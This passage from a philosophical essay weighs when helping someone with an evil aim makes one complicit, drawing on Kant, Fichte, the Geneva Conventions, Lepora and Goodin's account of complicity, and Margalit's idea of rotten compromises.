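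Fichte's advice suits someone who faces one angry man and is strong enough to bar the door. It would have been disastrous for most people who hid Jews, because refusing to answer would have revealed to the officers that someone was hiding there. Nisenbaum argues that only appeals to the pursuer can stop evil at its source, while a lie merely deflects it, though he accepts that such appeals would have mixed success. But the people in hiding would suffer whenever an appeal failed, so they have good reason to prefer the lie.

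### Needs and projects

Most of what the murderer wants has nothing to do with killing. Like anyone else, he needs food when he is hungry and treatment when he has pneumonia. Scanlon's distinction between needs and projects, in his example of the monument, explains how people can help the murderer without adopting his aim. They have as much reason to feed him as to feed anyone else who is hungry, but his project gives them no reason to help him kill.

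Posting the letter he wants to send his daughter is an ordinary favour that people may do or decline, because the letter is harmless. Food and medicine are harder to classify, because he needs them to live but will also use the strength they give him for whatever he does next.

### Wounded enemies

Armies face this problem whenever they capture wounded soldiers. Article 12 of the *Geneva Convention (I) for the Amelioration of the Condition of the Wounded* (1949) requires each side to care for the wounded in its power regardless of nationality, religion, political opinions or similar criteria, and forbids deliberately leaving them without medical help. Only urgent medical reasons may decide who gets treatment first, so an enemy with a severed artery comes before a compatriot with a broken wrist. According to the Petrie-Flom Center's *PILAC Report on Wartime Medical Care for Terrorists* (2015),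 the Convention also prohibits convicting or mistreating anyone for nursing the enemy's wounded, though some counterterrorism policies now contradict the law of war's protections.

These duties do not depend on whose cause is just. Gross explains in *Caring for Compatriots* that the law treats combatants equally partly because it is often hard to tell in practice which side's cause is just. A surgeon who is certain that her patient fought for something monstrous still owes him the same care. She is serving his need to stay alive, and she can still hope that his side loses.

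Dunford, of the University of Toronto, rejects this picture and holds that medicine is a weapon and the military surgeon is a kind of fighter, who should obey an order not to operate on the enemy. But fighters have duties to the wounded too. A soldier may not shoot an enemy lying helpless on a stretcher. Refusing to operate is not quite the same as shooting him, but an army that holds a wounded man also keeps his own side's doctors from reaching him, which makes it hard for that army to deny all responsibility if he dies.

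Captors who treat a wounded enemy soldier can hold him as a prisoner of war, so saving his life does not put him back at the front, even if he recovers enough to fight again. He resembles a disarmed attacker, whom others may lock up but have no need to kill.

A village doctor in a civil war may have nowhere to imprison the fighters she treats. Suppose she treats 100 fighters who would otherwise die, and 30 of them return to the fighting and kill two people each. Her treatment has saved 100 lives and led to 60 deaths. If the 30 killed four people each, it would have led to 120 deaths, and someone who only added up lives would tell her to stop.

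She has good reasons to carry on. She does not know which patients will kill, and refusing them all would mean letting 70 people die for what the other 30 may do. Doctors who made such estimates would also tend to favour their own side, and soon no wounded man would be safe in enemy hands. These reasons are much weaker if she knows that her patient is a commander who plans to massacre the next village as soon as he can walk. She should warn the village if she can. If she cannot, it seems right to keep him alive but put off the operation that would let him walk, because his need gives him a much weaker claim to a quick recovery than to survival.

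### Degrees of complicity

If the doctor does heal the commander, she contributes to the massacre without committing it. In *On complicity and compromise*, Lepora and Goodin (2017) reserve the word "complicity" for this kind of secondary contribution to someone else's wrong. A man who holds the victim still for a friend to stab is more than complicit, because the two commit the murder together. Someone who pardons the murderer years later may be less than complicit, since a pardon cannot help cause a crime that is already over.

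In their 2013 book, Lepora and Goodin argue that blame for complicity depends on four factors: how bad the main wrong is, how responsible the helper is for contributing, how much she contributes, and how far she shares the wrongdoer's purpose. Her responsibility depends on whether she acted voluntarily, knew she was contributing, and knew that the act was wrong. The size of her contribution depends partly on how close it is to the wrong, whether it is reversible, and how central it is.

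Lepora and Goodin define a contribution's centrality as the proportion of the ways the wrong might happen, weighted by probability, in which the contribution is essential. Suppose the murderer wants to buy a knife. He could probably get one elsewhere or use his hands, so perhaps the sale is essential in only 10% of the ways he might succeed. If hardly anyone else knows where his victim is, telling him might be essential in 80%.

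| | Centrality | Closeness to the murder | Chance to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Feeding him** | Near zero, if he can eat elsewhere | Remote | Good, as there is time to warn people |
| **Selling him a knife** | Low, if other shops sell knives | Closer | Fair |
| **Telling him where his victim is** | High, if few others know | Very close | Almost none |

A shopkeeper who sells a knife to a murderer, thinking he is a cook, has done nothing wrong. If he tells her he plans to kill someone with it and she sells it anyway, she is complicit, even if she hopes he will fail. Lepora and Goodin think it is enough for complicity that she knew, or should have known, that she might be contributing to a wrong. She is still complicit if the shop next door would have sold him a knife, because that makes her contribution less central but does not reduce it to nothing.

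On this view, someone who willingly tells the murderer where his victim is shares the blame for the murder, although Kant thought that telling the truth could never be part of the crime. Lepora and Goodin are surely right if she volunteers the information. If he has a gun to her head, she acts much less voluntarily, so she is less to blame. Varden reports that courts in the countries the Nazis had occupied drew a similar distinction after the war. They did not hold people criminally responsible for telling the truth under threat, but they held those who had volunteered information legally responsible for aiding the Nazis.

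The factors give an odd result if the murderer is starving and only you have food. He will kill nobody if he dies tonight, so the murder cannot happen without your meal, and the meal's centrality rises from almost nothing to 100%. It would be strange to conclude that feeding him is worse than selling him the knife. The factors measure how much you contribute to the wrong, but leave out that feeding him saves his life. You can also feed him and then lock the door. Selling him a knife for a murder meets no need that could weigh against your contribution.

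For this reason it matters that Lepora and Goodin speak only of *pro tanto* blame, which the need to save a life can outweigh. Mellema (2016), in *Complicity and Moral Accountability*, argues that any action that makes one an accomplice is blameworthy. After the Rwandan genocide of 1994, many of the killers fled to Zaire among more than a million refugees, where they controlled many of the camps and diverted food aid to their own forces. The French section of Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity, pulled out that year. Other agencies stayed because the refugees depended on them, though they knew that some of their food was feeding killers. If staying was the only way to keep children alive, it seems wrong to blame these agencies for it, though they had reason to regret what they were contributing to and to look for ways to reduce it.

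### Rotten compromises

An agency that stays in such a camp has to negotiate with the people who run it. In *Indecent Compromise, Decent Peace*, the philosopher Margalit (2006) asks which agreements with such people are too bad to make. He favours compromise, and would give up a good deal of justice for the sake of peace. But he thinks people should never make a *rotten* compromise, which he defines as an agreement that sets up or maintains a political order based on systematic cruelty and humiliation. By humiliation he means treating human beings as though they were not human. The people who suffer are usually not party to the agreement.

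By this standard, two zealots who divide a town between their creeds may have made a shabby bargain but not a rotten one. It would be rotten if they also agreed to enslave the followers of a third creed.

Margalit's main example is the agreement over slavery that made the United States Constitution possible. The agreement protected the import of slaves until 1808 and required states to return slaves who had escaped from other states. A defender could say that the founders believed the Union was the fastest way to end slavery. Margalit accepts this defence only if they believed it in good faith and expected slavery to end within about a generation, because nobody may sacrifice the lives of everyone already enslaved for the sake of their descendants. James Madison considered twenty more years of imports dishonourable, but defended the clause because the earlier arrangement had allowed them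 forever. Margalit replies that improving on the old arrangement is not enough.

In 2006 Margalit made the verdict depend on what the founders could reasonably have expected. He is blunter in *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises* (2009), a talk about his book, where he calls the recognition of slavery "a cockroach in the soup". The clause about escaped slaves is the best reason for this harsher verdict. Leaving slavery alone in the South might have been a failure to stop a wrong, but sending back people who had already escaped was much more like telling the murderer where his victim is.

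Margalit thinks an agreement can also be rotten because of who signs it. At Munich in 1938, Britain and France let Hitler take the Sudetenland, a German-speaking part of Czechoslovakia. Margalit thinks the same demand from a decent German statesman, made in the name of self-determination, would have rested on a moral argument, even if a flawed one. Hitler's signature made the agreement rotten because Nazism rejected the shared humanity on which morality depends, which Margalit calls radical evil. Compromise also tends to recognise the other side's point of view as legitimate, which is another reason not to compromise with such a regime.

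Yet in 1943 Britain and Germany exchanged badly wounded prisoners through neutral Sweden. That agreement was also with Hitler's government, but it is hard to see anything rotten about it. Munich gave Hitler land and power over the people who lived there, while the exchange sent injured men home. Philosophy Now's *Margalit and Limits to Political Compromise* notes that Munich strengthened the Nazi regime and so increased its cruelty. The partner's character matters a great deal, but mainly because it affects what the agreement will lead to.

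"Come what may" is also too strong. Margalit calls it an overstatement and allows a rotten compromise if it prevents much worse cruelty and humiliation. According to a review in Commonweal, he finds compromise with Stalin more acceptable than compromise with Hitler because Stalin's regime, however cruel, did not exclude some human beings from morality altogether. Asked about inhuman regimes with nuclear weapons, Margalit said it might be right to deal with them if they were using the weapons to coerce others. These exceptions are sensible, but they turn an absolute rule into a very strong presumption.

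### Evil or merely strange

All of this assumes that people can recognise an evil aim. The shopkeeper has to judge her customer's aim for herself, and how sure she must be depends on what she plans to do. Suppose that refusing a knife to an innocent cook does 1 unit of harm, that a murder does 10,000, and that there is a 10% chance that a murderer could not kill without her knife. If the probability that the customer is a murderer is p, selling the knife does an expected 0.1 × 10,000 × p, or 1,000p, units of harm, and refusing does 1 − p. She should refuse once p is above about 0.1%. If he were starving and asking for bread, a mistaken refusal could kill him, so she would need a much stronger suspicion to refuse. She would also need much better evidence before using force.

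Whatever the probability, she needs some idea of what makes an aim evil. It might be malice, the wish that somebody fare badly. It might be that achieving the aim requires victims who do not consent. Or it might be that the person denies others any moral standing, as Margalit says the Nazis did. These criteria disagree about several cases:

| Aim | Malice | Victims who do not consent | Denies others' standing |
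|---|---|---|---|
| Filling a shed with paperclips | No | No | No |
| Killing a rival out of jealousy | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Deporting people to their deaths to further one's career | Not necessarily | Yes | Yes |
| Fighting a duel to the death with a willing enemy | Yes | No | No |
| Burning heretics to save souls | No | Yes | Disputed |
| Sending a guilty burglar to prison | No | Yes | No |
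| Raising pigs for meat | No | Disputed | Disputed |

Malice is a good reason to give a wish no weight, but an aim can be evil without malice. According to Nisenbaum, Eichmann wrote that a life of taking orders was very comfortable and reduced one's need to think. Historians have found plenty of hatred in what he said after the war, but his victims would have had just as strong a complaint against an ambitious clerk who felt nothing toward them. The aliens in Yudkowsky's story love the children they eat. The duellists are full of malice, but each has agreed to the risk. Someone might well refuse to lend them pistols, but lending a pistol to a man planning an ambush would be much worse.

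If evil aims are those that deny some people moral standing, they include the aims of slavery and Nazism. This denial also helps explain why people find such regimes so hard to bargain with. But the definition leaves out the ordinary murderer, who may know that his rival is a person with rights and kill him anyway. It may also leave out the zealot who burns heretics, since he can say that he takes the heretic's soul more seriously than anyone else does.

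Lack of consent works better as a criterion. It covers the jealous murderer, the clerk and the zealot, but not the collector. A burglar does not consent to prison but has no right to go free, so applying the criterion requires some view about people's rights, which brings back many of the old disagreements. But it has a practical advantage over the other two criteria, because much of the evidence comes from someone other than the person judging. She can ask the heretics whether they consent, without having to know the zealot's motives or understand his theory of souls.

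A vegetarian may think that a farmer's aim of slaughtering his pigs is evil, while the farmer thinks her aim is merely strange. They can agree about his motives and still disagree about whether the pigs have a claim not to be killed. If he offers to pay her to drive the pigs to the slaughterhouse, she can refuse without proving that she is right, since he can hire another driver. To justify hiding the pigs and lying to him about where they are, she would need to show that they have such a claim, and her certainty would not be enough to show it.
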